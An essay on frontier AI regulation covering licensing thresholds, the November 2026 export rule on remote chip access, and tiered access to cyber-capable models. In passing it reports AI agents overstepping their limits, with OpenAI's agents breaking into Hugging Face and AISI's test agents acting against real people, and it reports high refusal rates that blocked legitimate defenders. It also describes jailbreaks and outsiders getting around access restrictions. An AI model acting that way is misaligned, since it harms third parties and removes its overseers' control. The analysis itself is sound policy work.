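A developer's size is a good guide to who will have a dangerous ability first, but within months it becomes a poor guide to who has it. If training methods improve threefold to sixfold a year, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $55 million to $69 million to match four months later. A company with revenue well under $500 million could pay that. It would have much the same ability as the large developer had four months earlier, but fewer duties, and none under the FRONTIER Act if its model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

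Small firms that adapt other companies' models pose another problem. The FRONTIER Act counts the operations in both the original training run and later fine-tuning, so an adapted version of a model above the threshold is also a frontier model. This is sensible because fine-tuning takes little computation and can remove every refusal. But an adapted version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would stay below the threshold because the original is below it.

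A better design would base the expensive duties on size and a few basic ones on ability. Every developer whose model reached a given level on official tests of hacking or biology would have to report it and follow rules on publishing the weights, whatever the developer's revenue. The government could provide the tests free of charge, since they are cheap to run, though a safe place to run them is not cheap. S. 5616 also allowed the government's standards institute to give developers technical help, which is more useful to a firm that lacks skill than the threat of a fine. It is hard to decide which developers must take the test, because a threshold based on computation would miss efficient models, while testing every developer would leave thousands of harmless models waiting to be tested.

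### Actors who ignore the law

Nearly all malicious actors get their models from another developer, and a licence can require that developer to monitor its users, keep dangerous weights private, detect copying and protect its files. These requirements can hinder a terrorist group even though it won't apply for a licence itself, which critics often treat as a decisive objection to licensing.

Licensing also makes unlicensed development a crime in itself. At present, someone who trains a dangerous model in secret may have broken no law until they use it. With a licence requirement, the police could intervene earlier, and the prospect of 20 years in prison might stop engineers or investors with something to lose from helping, even if it didn't deter a fanatic. Senator Mark Warner would go further and prohibit software meant to bypass AI safety controls, according to Crowell & Moring. Because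 such software is easy to copy, his ban would probably work better against websites that offer it openly than against individuals who already have it.

Neither approach does much about weights that are already public. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Someone with no connection to the developer who had already downloaded the weights could apparently keep using them.

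### Developers in other countries

Foreign developers are harder to regulate, because many are legitimate companies that American law can't easily reach. S. 5616 covered any large model that people in the United States could use, wherever its developer was, including Chinese open-weight models. The government could have stopped American cloud companies from hosting such a model, but it couldn't have made a company in Beijing withdraw it or stopped Americans from downloading it elsewhere.

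A government can influence companies that sell in a large market by making access conditional on compliance. OpenAI and Google will comply with European law to keep their European customers. A company that gives its weights away has less to lose from being shut out, and people outside the regulated market can still use the weights against people inside it. Since the leading open-weight developers are mostly Chinese, an American licence would have the least effect on the models that malicious actors can get most easily.

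A licence could also slow American companies while their foreign competitors continued. If a 90-day review delayed each American release and Chinese developers did not delay theirs, a four-month lead over open-weight models would shrink to about one month. The loss would probably be smaller than this, because Chinese developers that train on the answers of American models would have to wait for those models too. Also, if the American company let defenders use its model during the review, they could repair some of the flaws the model found before attackers had access to it.

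An international agreement would reduce both problems. The Sanders–Casar bill would direct the United States to seek agreements against building superintelligence worldwide, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. A narrower agreement on publishing weights might be easier to reach, because a government that publishes no weights can still be attacked with weights that others publish. Without an agreement, domestic licensing mainly reduces the danger from domestic developers, which is still useful because they build the most capable models.

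### Whether a regulator could judge a model

People who favour licences often compare them with drug approval. In the United States, a company can't sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed its trials. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell found several problems with applying this system to frontier models. A drug is a definite product, but a developer may update a model every few weeks and customers may connect it to new tools. Experts often can't put a probability on the harms from AI. The risks can also spread from one user or system to another, and responsibility is divided among many companies.

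Carpenter and Ezell concluded that simply copying drug approval would be a mistake, but they didn't rule out approval permanently. They thought regulators could learn from other kinds of AI regulation and better tests would remove some of the difficulties. Both have happened to some extent since 2024. AISI and CAISI now test models from several countries and report results, some of which developers dislike. But a safety test can cause harm, as AISI discovered when its agents acted against real people and organisations. A licensing office that tested every frontier model would face that danger repeatedly.

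Funding would also be a problem. S. 5616 authorised $50 million for its office and let it hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules. The FDA spends roughly $7 billion a year, about 140 times as much, though it reviews far more products. The FRONTIER Act authorises no money for the official who would write most of its rules within 180 days, and it lets her charge fees only to cover the cost of registering developers.

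The FRONTIER Act addresses this shortage by licensing private organisations as verifiers. They can pay more than the government and might recruit people who would never join a federal agency. But the developer chooses its verifier and presumably pays it, so a strict verifier may lose business. The bill counters this with rules on conflicts of interest, and a verifier can lose its licence if models it has approved turn out to be unsafe. The bill also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Few organisations might take the work without that protection, but it leaves the loss of a licence as almost the only penalty for carelessness, and the office responsible for revoking licences may be too small to detect careless work.

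### The companies that asked for licences

Established companies can benefit from expensive rules. If compliance costs every developer $5 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue spends 1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $10 million spends half. S. 5616 stated that new requirements should not keep out new entrants, but it had no size threshold to prevent this.

Size thresholds solve the problem by exempting newcomers, but this creates the gap described above. A legislator can't fully satisfy both critics who fear a cartel and critics who fear careless small developers. Free official tests and technical help would ease this conflict by reducing what a small firm has to spend to meet the same standard.

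The companies' positions over time don't fit the simplest version of the cartel theory, in which large firms always want more regulation. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license developers. In May 2025, when Senator Cruz asked him how harmful it would be for the United States to require prior approval for AI, as Cruz believed Europe did, Altman said it would be "disastrous". By then OpenAI had strong competitors in China, the Trump administration opposed new rules, and a licence might have delayed OpenAI more than protected it.

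In September 2026 OpenAI changed course again and called for mandatory national safety rules. Reuters reported the change in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, seven weeks after the company disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The attack may have changed minds at OpenAI, or the company may have expected regulation and wanted to influence it. Mandatory rules need not include a licence, however. Later that month Altman signed the voluntary White House accord, and there is no sign that he has returned to his 2023 proposal.

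Federal rules can also benefit large companies by replacing stricter ones. The FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft and the Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft would all override some state laws. Anthropic's draft would mostly burden companies of Anthropic's own size, which counts against the idea that Anthropic wants to shut out small rivals. But the draft would also make it harder for the federal government to shut down a model, as the Commerce Department did in June when it ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5.

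Microsoft still supported licensing in October 2023 but had moved away from it by May 2025, when Brad Smith asked senators for light-touch regulation. Its chief executive was not among the six who signed the White House accord. But Microsoft's reasons for supporting licensing in 2023 have become stronger, because open-weight models are now only months behind the frontier and well-equipped developers have failed to contain their own agents.

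## Controls on computing power

A developer that ignores a licensing law still needs chips. Training a highly capable model from scratch takes thousands of specialised processors running for months, and very few companies can supply them. Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI developers use, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and TSMC relies on machines only the Dutch company ASML can build. A government with influence over these companies can deny chips to a developer that would never apply for a licence.

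Chips are also easier to control than weights or training methods. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them, and an engineer can explain a method in conversation, but a chip that goes to one data centre isn't available to another. Chips in large numbers cost millions of dollars and use enough electricity for inspectors to notice. Their performance is also measurable, so a law can set a numerical limit. Compute, the processing power that trains or runs a model, is therefore the best candidate for a resource that a malicious actor needs and a state can control, but only for work that takes a lot of it.

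### Data centres as checkpoints

Microsoft's 2023 blueprint proposed licensing data centres as well as models. Developers would have to train and run highly capable models in licensed data centres, whose operators would have to show that they could keep out hackers and intruders. The operators would also have know-your-customer (KYC) duties like those of banks, which must verify customers' identities and watch for suspicious activity. A careless start-up would have to satisfy a regulator before it could rent enough chips, and a malicious developer would have to deceive a company that could lose its own licence. Microsoft, which runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses, also stood to gain from this kind of licence.

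Congress hasn't enacted the idea, but the Biden administration tried to introduce the customer checks by regulation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, proposed them in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The proposal relied on an executive order that Donald Trump issued on 19 January 2021. According to the law firm Blank Rome, it would require American companies that rent out computing capacity, and their foreign resellers, to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any they knew to be training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. It would also let the Commerce Department cut off particular foreigners, or whole jurisdictions, from American cloud services.

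The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the administration had published no clear evidence that the plan would work or was better than the alternatives, and that the plan could make foreign customers distrust American cloud companies. The first objection is stronger for small customers than for large ones, because a hacker who needs one server for a week can use a stolen card and a false name, as the trade in Claude accounts shows. Somebody who wants hundreds of chips for months has to sign a contract worth millions of dollars, so the supplier has good reason to find out who will pay.

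The policy database AGORA still listed the plan as a proposal, based on a copy from March 2025, and no final version seems to have followed. The Trump administration also considered a much broader control on the chips themselves. The Commerce Department reportedly drafted a rule requiring American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, then withdrew it in March 2026 (Eastland, 2026, *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits*).

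### The rule of November 2026

American export rules have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). On 15 November, BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from getting around the restrictions through "remote computing arrangements" in third countries. The interim final rule binds companies while the agency collects comments. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

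The duty to get a licence falls first on any company that exports advanced chips, or servers containing them, or passes them on abroad. It needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre that gives covered companies more than a set amount of computing power. A covered company is one headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, a group of 22 that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Being aware of a high probability that the chips are going to such a data centre counts as knowledge, so an exporter can't protect itself by not asking.

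A data centre operator that already has the chips also needs a licence if it later starts serving covered companies above the limit, because the rule treats this change of use as a transfer. As WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out, this applies even if the operator had no part in importing the chips, and there is no exception for American-owned data centres abroad. Operators that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

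The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. The rule counts all the chips that covered companies can use at one data centre, plus those at "linked" data centres, which share work over a network as a single system. An operator therefore can't avoid the limit by spreading one large cluster over several buildings.

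A subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The rule also covers work done on a Chinese company's behalf. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the example of a data centre whose customer is not itself covered but trains models for, or provides them to, a company that is. Read literally, this could affect a European developer that rents chips in Malaysia and sells access to its model in Shanghai.

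A chip exporter must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping.

The one notable exception is for systems that only rank or recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops. They may exceed the limit if the exporter reports the arrangement.

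The rule is also meant to block two other routes to chips. To prevent smuggling, it requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned and the supplier reports every month. To stop Chinese companies from having their own designs made abroad, it gives foreign chip factories fewer ways to show that a design doesn't need a licence.

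The new rule formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS said in May 2025 it would not enforce. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a worldwide licensing system with easy terms for allies and caps for many other countries. The earlier rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, and the new rule removes that control. The old system was more generous for small orders, since a customer could receive 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a licence.

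### The dispute over legal authority

Export law traditionally covers items sent abroad and technology disclosed to foreigners. In 2009 BIS advised that providing cloud computing capacity was not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS later supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to cloud access. WilmerHale infers from this that the agency thought it needed a new law. The bill hasn't passed, so it is unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of its interim final rule on remote access.

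BIS probably has a stronger legal case when it controls chip sales based on what the buyer will do with the chips, since export law has long restricted goods by their end use. Its case is weaker when a data centre signs a new customer. This counts as a transfer within the country under the rule, although the chips stay where they are and only the customer sending them instructions is new.

BIS also claims that some past rentals were illegal. Since 2023 its rules have required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" with its headquarters in a covered country. The agency now says this requirement always covered chips in a third country if such a company remotely used more than half of the data centre's computing power. It advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deployments "contestable", and National Law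 Review ridicules them as a surprise to companies that had followed the law as BIS enforced it. These firms advise the affected companies, but the 2009 and 2014 opinions give their clients a real argument.

According to Lau and colleagues, the updated AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban both the sale of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them, and members of Congress hope to attach chip restrictions to the yearly defence bill.

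### What twelve million units can train

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit values, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. According to National Law Review, exceeding the limit takes 758 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each.

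At 16 bits, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. No training run achieves this peak speed, because chips have to wait for data and for one another. If the cluster runs at 40% of the peak, it performs 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, or about 2.3 × 10²⁴ in 90 days, which is about a ninth of the 2 × 10²⁵ that Epoch AI estimates for training GPT-4.

The table shows how long other jobs would take at the same rate. The first two rows assume a model with 20 billion parameters and use the common rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or fragment of a word).

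| Job | Operations | Time at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 40 seconds |
| Training on 151 million exchanges, the number Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, at 2,000 tokens each | 3.6 × 10²² | A day and a half |
| DeepSeek-V3, at a sixth of GPT-4's computation | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | About four months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at half of GPT-4's computation | 1 × 10²⁵ | About 13 months |
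| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | About two years |
| A model at the FRONTIER Act's threshold | 1 × 10²⁶ | More than ten years |

The figures for the two DeepSeek models are upper estimates. All the times depend on the assumptions about the chips. If the chips worked at 20% of their peak, every job would take twice as long. If the developer could do all the arithmetic with 8-bit values, the same chips would be twice as fast and training DeepSeek-V3 would take two months. The calculation also leaves out failed runs and experiments, which can use a lot of computation before the final run starts.

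The limit therefore prevents a covered company from training a frontier model in one such data centre on a competitive schedule. A model that takes ten years to train is obsolete long before it is finished. But the limit still allows the company to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, which outperformed GPT-4. Renting the chips for the four months of training would cost about $4.6 million, assuming $2 per chip per hour. A medium-sized company or a well-funded criminal organisation could afford that, but most individuals could not.

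The rule limits how fast a customer can compute but not how much in total, so a patient developer can train for longer. Better training methods will also make the limit less effective each year, as they do with a licensing threshold based on computation.

The limit hardly affects someone who starts with an existing model. The fine-tuning job in the first row would take about an hour on a single eight-chip server, with 1% of the computing power the rule allows. Running a downloaded model for a single attack takes similarly little computing power. Even the attacker that Wallace and colleagues imagined, with millions of dollars for chips, could stay below the limit. A limit low enough to stop these activities would require thousands of universities and small companies to get licences.

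### Smuggling and other ways around the limit

The 95 servers that exceed the limit could fit in one shipping container, so export officers have to find a fairly small cargo. At about 10 kilowatts each, the servers would use roughly 1 megawatt. In May 2025, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. A smaller installation is easier to hide among ordinary computers.

Closing the rental market may also increase smuggling. National Law Review observes that Chinese companies had little reason to divert chips illegally while they could apparently rent them legally. The new rule removes that option for large users, which makes a smuggled chip more valuable.

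Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, shows how slow enforcement can be. The company was accused of helping to provide restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues, citing the New York Times, report that Commerce Department agents investigated it for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026 the department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send them American technology.

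If the allegations are true, the case also shows a weakness in the new customer checks. The exporter relies largely on what the data centre reports about its customers. A data centre helping to evade the rules can write false reports, and an exporter that wants the sale may not check them closely. Physical evidence is harder to fake. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) notes that Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, and Nvidia has said it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

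A covered company can also stay within the law by renting less than the limit from each of several unconnected data centres. It could fine-tune one model in Malaysia, test another in Brazil and serve customers from a third country. Combining the sites for a single large training run would be harder, because the network connection might make them "linked" and put them over the limit. Each data centre also has to count all its covered customers together, so the first customer may use up most of the allowance.

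Rentals inside the United States are a larger gap, because the rule applies only to chips that someone exports or transfers abroad, not to those in a data centre in Virginia. The January 2024 proposal would have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report large training runs. Without it, the new rule restricts a Chinese company's access to American chips more in Malaysia than in Virginia.

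### Approved sales to China

The Trump administration was approving direct sales while it prepared to restrict rentals. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to selected Chinese customers. A month later, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for such exports with case-by-case review. Under the conditions for approval listed in the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the amount sold for use in the United States, and buyers must screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

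Licensing records that a House committee chairman released in November show approvals for nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by 11 May, including 75,000 for Alibaba and 150,000 for Tencent. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. If Alibaba's chips were all H200s, which have the same TPP as H100s, they would provide about 100 times the limit on remote access. At 40% of their peak speed, they could repeat GPT-4's training in about eight days.

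None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China, so China may not yet have gained this computing power. The approvals still show that the control depends on a political decision that can change within a year. They also weaken the case for refusing a smaller Chinese company 1,000 chips in Malaysia, unless the government has a specific reason to distrust that company more than Alibaba.

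### Headquarters and intent

Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists the dangers BIS cites to justify the rule: weapons of mass destruction, sophisticated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and changes in the military balance. The first two are central to the threat model of malicious actors. But the rule selects companies by headquarters and ownership, which are poor evidence of whether a company means harm.

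The rule covers a Chinese company that wants to train a large model for reading medical scans, but not the French-speaking hacktivist who attacked 42 organisations or an extortion group that rents chips through a company in a country without an embargo. It also has no test of how carefully a developer works, so it treats a Chinese laboratory with excellent safeguards the same as one with none, and it would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face.

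The location of a company's headquarters is a better guide to which government can put pressure on it. A Chinese developer may have no military purpose and still be unable to refuse the security services' request for its model. Location is therefore a reasonable basis for policy on rival states, but it is less useful against terrorists and criminals, who mostly use models trained by others. To reach them through controls on compute, a regulator would have to ask what customers are doing with the chips, which is closer to what Microsoft proposed in 2023.

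### Whether controls speed up rival supply

A state can control compute only while the chips are made by a few companies that it can influence. China makes its own chips, notably Huawei's Ascend line, and an American export rule has little practical effect on a Chinese company that buys them from a Chinese factory. Nvidia, which loses sales under the controls, has long argued that they help its Chinese competitors. Customers who can't get Nvidia chips buy from Huawei instead, which funds Huawei's research, and their engineers adapt their software to its hardware. If the chips become good enough to export, data centres in other countries could buy them without any American conditions, and a malicious developer could rent them there.

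The argument assumes that China would have tried less hard to make its own chips if it could buy foreign ones freely. That is doubtful, because Beijing was spending heavily on its chip industry years before the controls of October 2022. The United States and its allies also restrict sales of the most advanced chip-making machines to China, which limits how many good chips Chinese factories can produce, even with enough money and customers.

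The risk is greater in the five countries that now need licences. A data centre company in Indonesia or Brazil had little reason to prefer Chinese chips while American ones were better and easy to buy. Now it may have to wait for a licence and show an exporter the results of its checks on its customers. If many such companies choose slower chips that come without conditions, the United States will lose influence over data centres it could have supplied. BIS can reduce this risk by deciding quickly on licences for operators with reliable customer checks.

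## Controls on who may use a model

Most malicious actors don't need a large cluster of chips, because they use a model somebody else trained. The developer of that model decides who can use it and on what terms. In April 2026 Anthropic limited a new model to about 50 organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws, and OpenAI has since restricted its models' strongest hacking abilities to users it has checked.

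### From full secrecy to open weights

Shevlane (2022) pointed out in *Structured Access* that a model is both information people can copy and a tool people can use. Publishing the weights gives people both, but a developer can instead host the model and let people use it without giving them the information. Shevlane called this hosted approach structured access, and it needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from escaping the use controls by altering the model or building their own version.

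Some use controls are part of the model, such as trained refusals, and others are part of the access procedure. A developer that doesn't want its model used to diagnose illnesses could remove medical texts from the training data, but it is simpler to refuse access to customers who want to use it that way.

Publishing only part of a model is a poor substitute for controlling who may use it. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive, but users could find replacement code online. Shevlane concluded that developers cannot publish enough technical information to support a model's good uses without also enabling the bad ones.

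His distinction suggests a scale of release, from secrecy to open weights.

| Form of release | What the developer can see | What it can limit | What it can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Whatever it records of its own staff and agents | Everything | Everything, unless somebody steals the weights |
| Hosted, for named organisations | Every request, but not always who typed it | Who joins, for what purpose and with which abilities | Access |
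| Hosted, with extra abilities for checked users | The same | Abilities by tier, and the number of requests | Access, or a single ability |
| Hosted, for anyone in permitted countries | Every request, sometimes under a false name | Refusals, filters and the number of requests | Access, until the user opens another account |
| Copies on selected users' own hardware | Little or nothing | Who receives a copy | In theory, a copy that needs a key with an expiry date |
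| Open weights | Nothing | Nothing after release | Nothing |

Keeping a model secret doesn't protect anyone from the developer's own mistakes. OpenAI was using its research model only internally when the agents attacked Hugging Face. For more openly released models, researchers have tried to build models that stop working if someone fine-tunes them. Shevlane thought controls on local copies would be hard to enforce, because the user owns the computer.

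### How a company sorts its users

In May 2026, OpenAI's programme for security professionals had three levels of access, described in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Ordinary customers got GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Defenders vetted by OpenAI got the same model with fewer refusals, for work such as analysing malware and testing fixes. A smaller group got GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for penetration testing.

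OpenAI reorganised the programme under the name Daybreak on 10 August (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). The Blue tier removes the filters around the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Red tier adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and to do better at some specialised hacking tasks. Members of both tiers must verify their identity, sign legal statements and keep to approved uses, and OpenAI monitors what they do. Since September, individual members have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that prevents anyone from logging in with a stolen password alone.

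On OpenAI's set of advanced hacking requests, the ordinary model completed 1.5%, the Blue version 2.0% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. Blue removes the filters but not the model's trained tendency to refuse, which evidently accounts for nearly all the refusals on this test. A defender in the Blue tier therefore gets more help with everyday security work but almost none with advanced work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

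Purpose is harder to check than identity. In a demonstration OpenAI published in May, GPT-5.5 refused a user's request to try a known attack on a live website, even with trusted access, but GPT-5.5-Cyber complied. Nothing in the published request showed that the user had permission to attack the site. With GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI mostly relies on having vetted the user beforehand. It said it would widen access as it became more confident about which systems people were targeting and whether their work was authorised.

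A regional ban applies whatever a user's purpose, so a company can remove someone without proving harmful intent, as Anthropic did with the two toxin researchers. However, users can easily get around the ban with false accounts.

Anthropic's published biology cases show that it relies mainly on filters in that field. It could instead give scientists access individually, as OpenAI does with security professionals, but reviewers vetting the scientists in those cases would also have struggled to tell what they intended.

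### Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to partners in its Project Glasswing programme, for defensive security work. The launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI*. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers*, the programmer Willison (2026) thought the restriction sounded necessary.

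Outsiders reportedly gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model on the first day. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), citing Bloomberg, describes them as a handful of people in a private chat group, one of whom worked for an Anthropic contractor. They used that person's access and some leaked information about the company's habits to guess where the model was. They had reportedly not used it for cyberattacks, but they still had access about two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

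David Lindner, security chief at the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that every addition to the group made a leak more likely. If each organisation independently had a 1% chance of letting an outsider in during a year, the chance of at least one intrusion would be 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. Lindner also inferred that China must already have the model, but the only evidence he offered was the ease of this intrusion. An outsider who gets into a hosted model doesn't have the weights, so the developer can still end the access once it notices.

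Partners in the programme found flaws much faster than anyone could repair them. After a month, they had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. The model reported 6,202 flaws that it rated as serious. Security firms and Anthropic's staff checked 1,752 of them, found that 91% were real, and confirmed 62% as serious. If the rest are similar, the scan found nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

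By 22 May Anthropic had told the projects' maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had repaired 75. Many of the reports were recent, and some repairs may have gone uncounted. But maintainers are often volunteers, and several said they were short of capacity. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. The company says a serious flaw takes two weeks to repair on average. If that average covers only finished repairs, it leaves out the slowest cases and is too low.

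According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries on 2 June, including power, water and healthcare companies. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first.

### OpenAI's "Critical" finding

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

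- it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them, without human intervention;
- it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

In tests led by experts, Astra used previously unknown flaws to break out of a hardened web browser and take full control of a hardened operating system. These published examples cover fewer systems than "many" suggests, though OpenAI may have other evidence. Choosing the stricter label is cautious and also good advertising. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI considers sales to cyber defenders a critical source of revenue, and in April Altman had dismissed Anthropic's promotion of Mythos as "fear-based marketing".

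OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards. It planned to offer the model generally, but to limit advanced hacking work to a small group of testers at first and open it to Daybreak Blue later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the new safeguards also address unauthorised actions by the model itself, which checks on users can't prevent.

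In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding within eight attempts. The safeguards therefore also depend on OpenAI noticing repeated attempts and closing the account.

In November OpenAI offered a more capable hacking model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays reports that the model found at least 81 new flaws in Firefox. CyberScoop reported 948 vulnerabilities with working attacks in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. TechCrunch made the weaker claim of 948 potential issues and put the cost of the search at $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per issue.

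OpenAI says "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* adds NATO's communications agency, the European Union's cyber agency ENISA and the national agencies of France, Germany and Poland to the participants. The models helped Poland's response team find six flaws in router software. The manufacturer released fixes, and the team confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had observed. Stopping observed attacks is better evidence of protection than a count of flaws, because attackers might never have found most of the flaws counted.

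Google also gave its Gemini 4 Argon model a restricted start in September.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while only a few Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5. Three days later the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

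The order didn't require Anthropic to withdraw the models from Americans. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality.

Amazon researchers had prompted the order by finding a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the order barely reduced the hacking ability available to people, though it could still have been a reasonable precaution while the government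 didn't know how much the bypass let them do.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and public access to Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had built a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also stops harmless programming requests more often, and these then go to an older model.

### Giving defenders a head start

The programmes for cyber defenders are examples of differential access, a strategy of giving defenders stronger abilities than attackers can get. Access should be narrower for more dangerous abilities. A developer can promote a weak ability to every defender, offer a stronger one to selected groups under supervision, and limit the strongest to a few. Under the strictest version, the developer or a government could run the model and offer other organisations simulated attacks as a service, without giving them access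 to the model.

Those running such a scheme have to choose defenders by how many people depend on them and how safely they can handle a dangerous tool. These criteria often conflict. Many people depend on a hospital, but it may have old computers and no security team, while a large bank meets both criteria. Anthropic estimates that for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing such partners is a sensible way to protect many people quickly, but it favours large organisations.

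Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers to need the most advanced tools. After its expansion, Glasswing has roughly 200 partners, which is 0.1% of 200,000. Small organisations can still benefit when their suppliers repair shared software. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for those who protect essential services. It also lets approved companies build its models into their own security products. A hospital that buys such a product doesn't need its own AI engineers, but the supplier becomes one more company whose employees could misuse the access.

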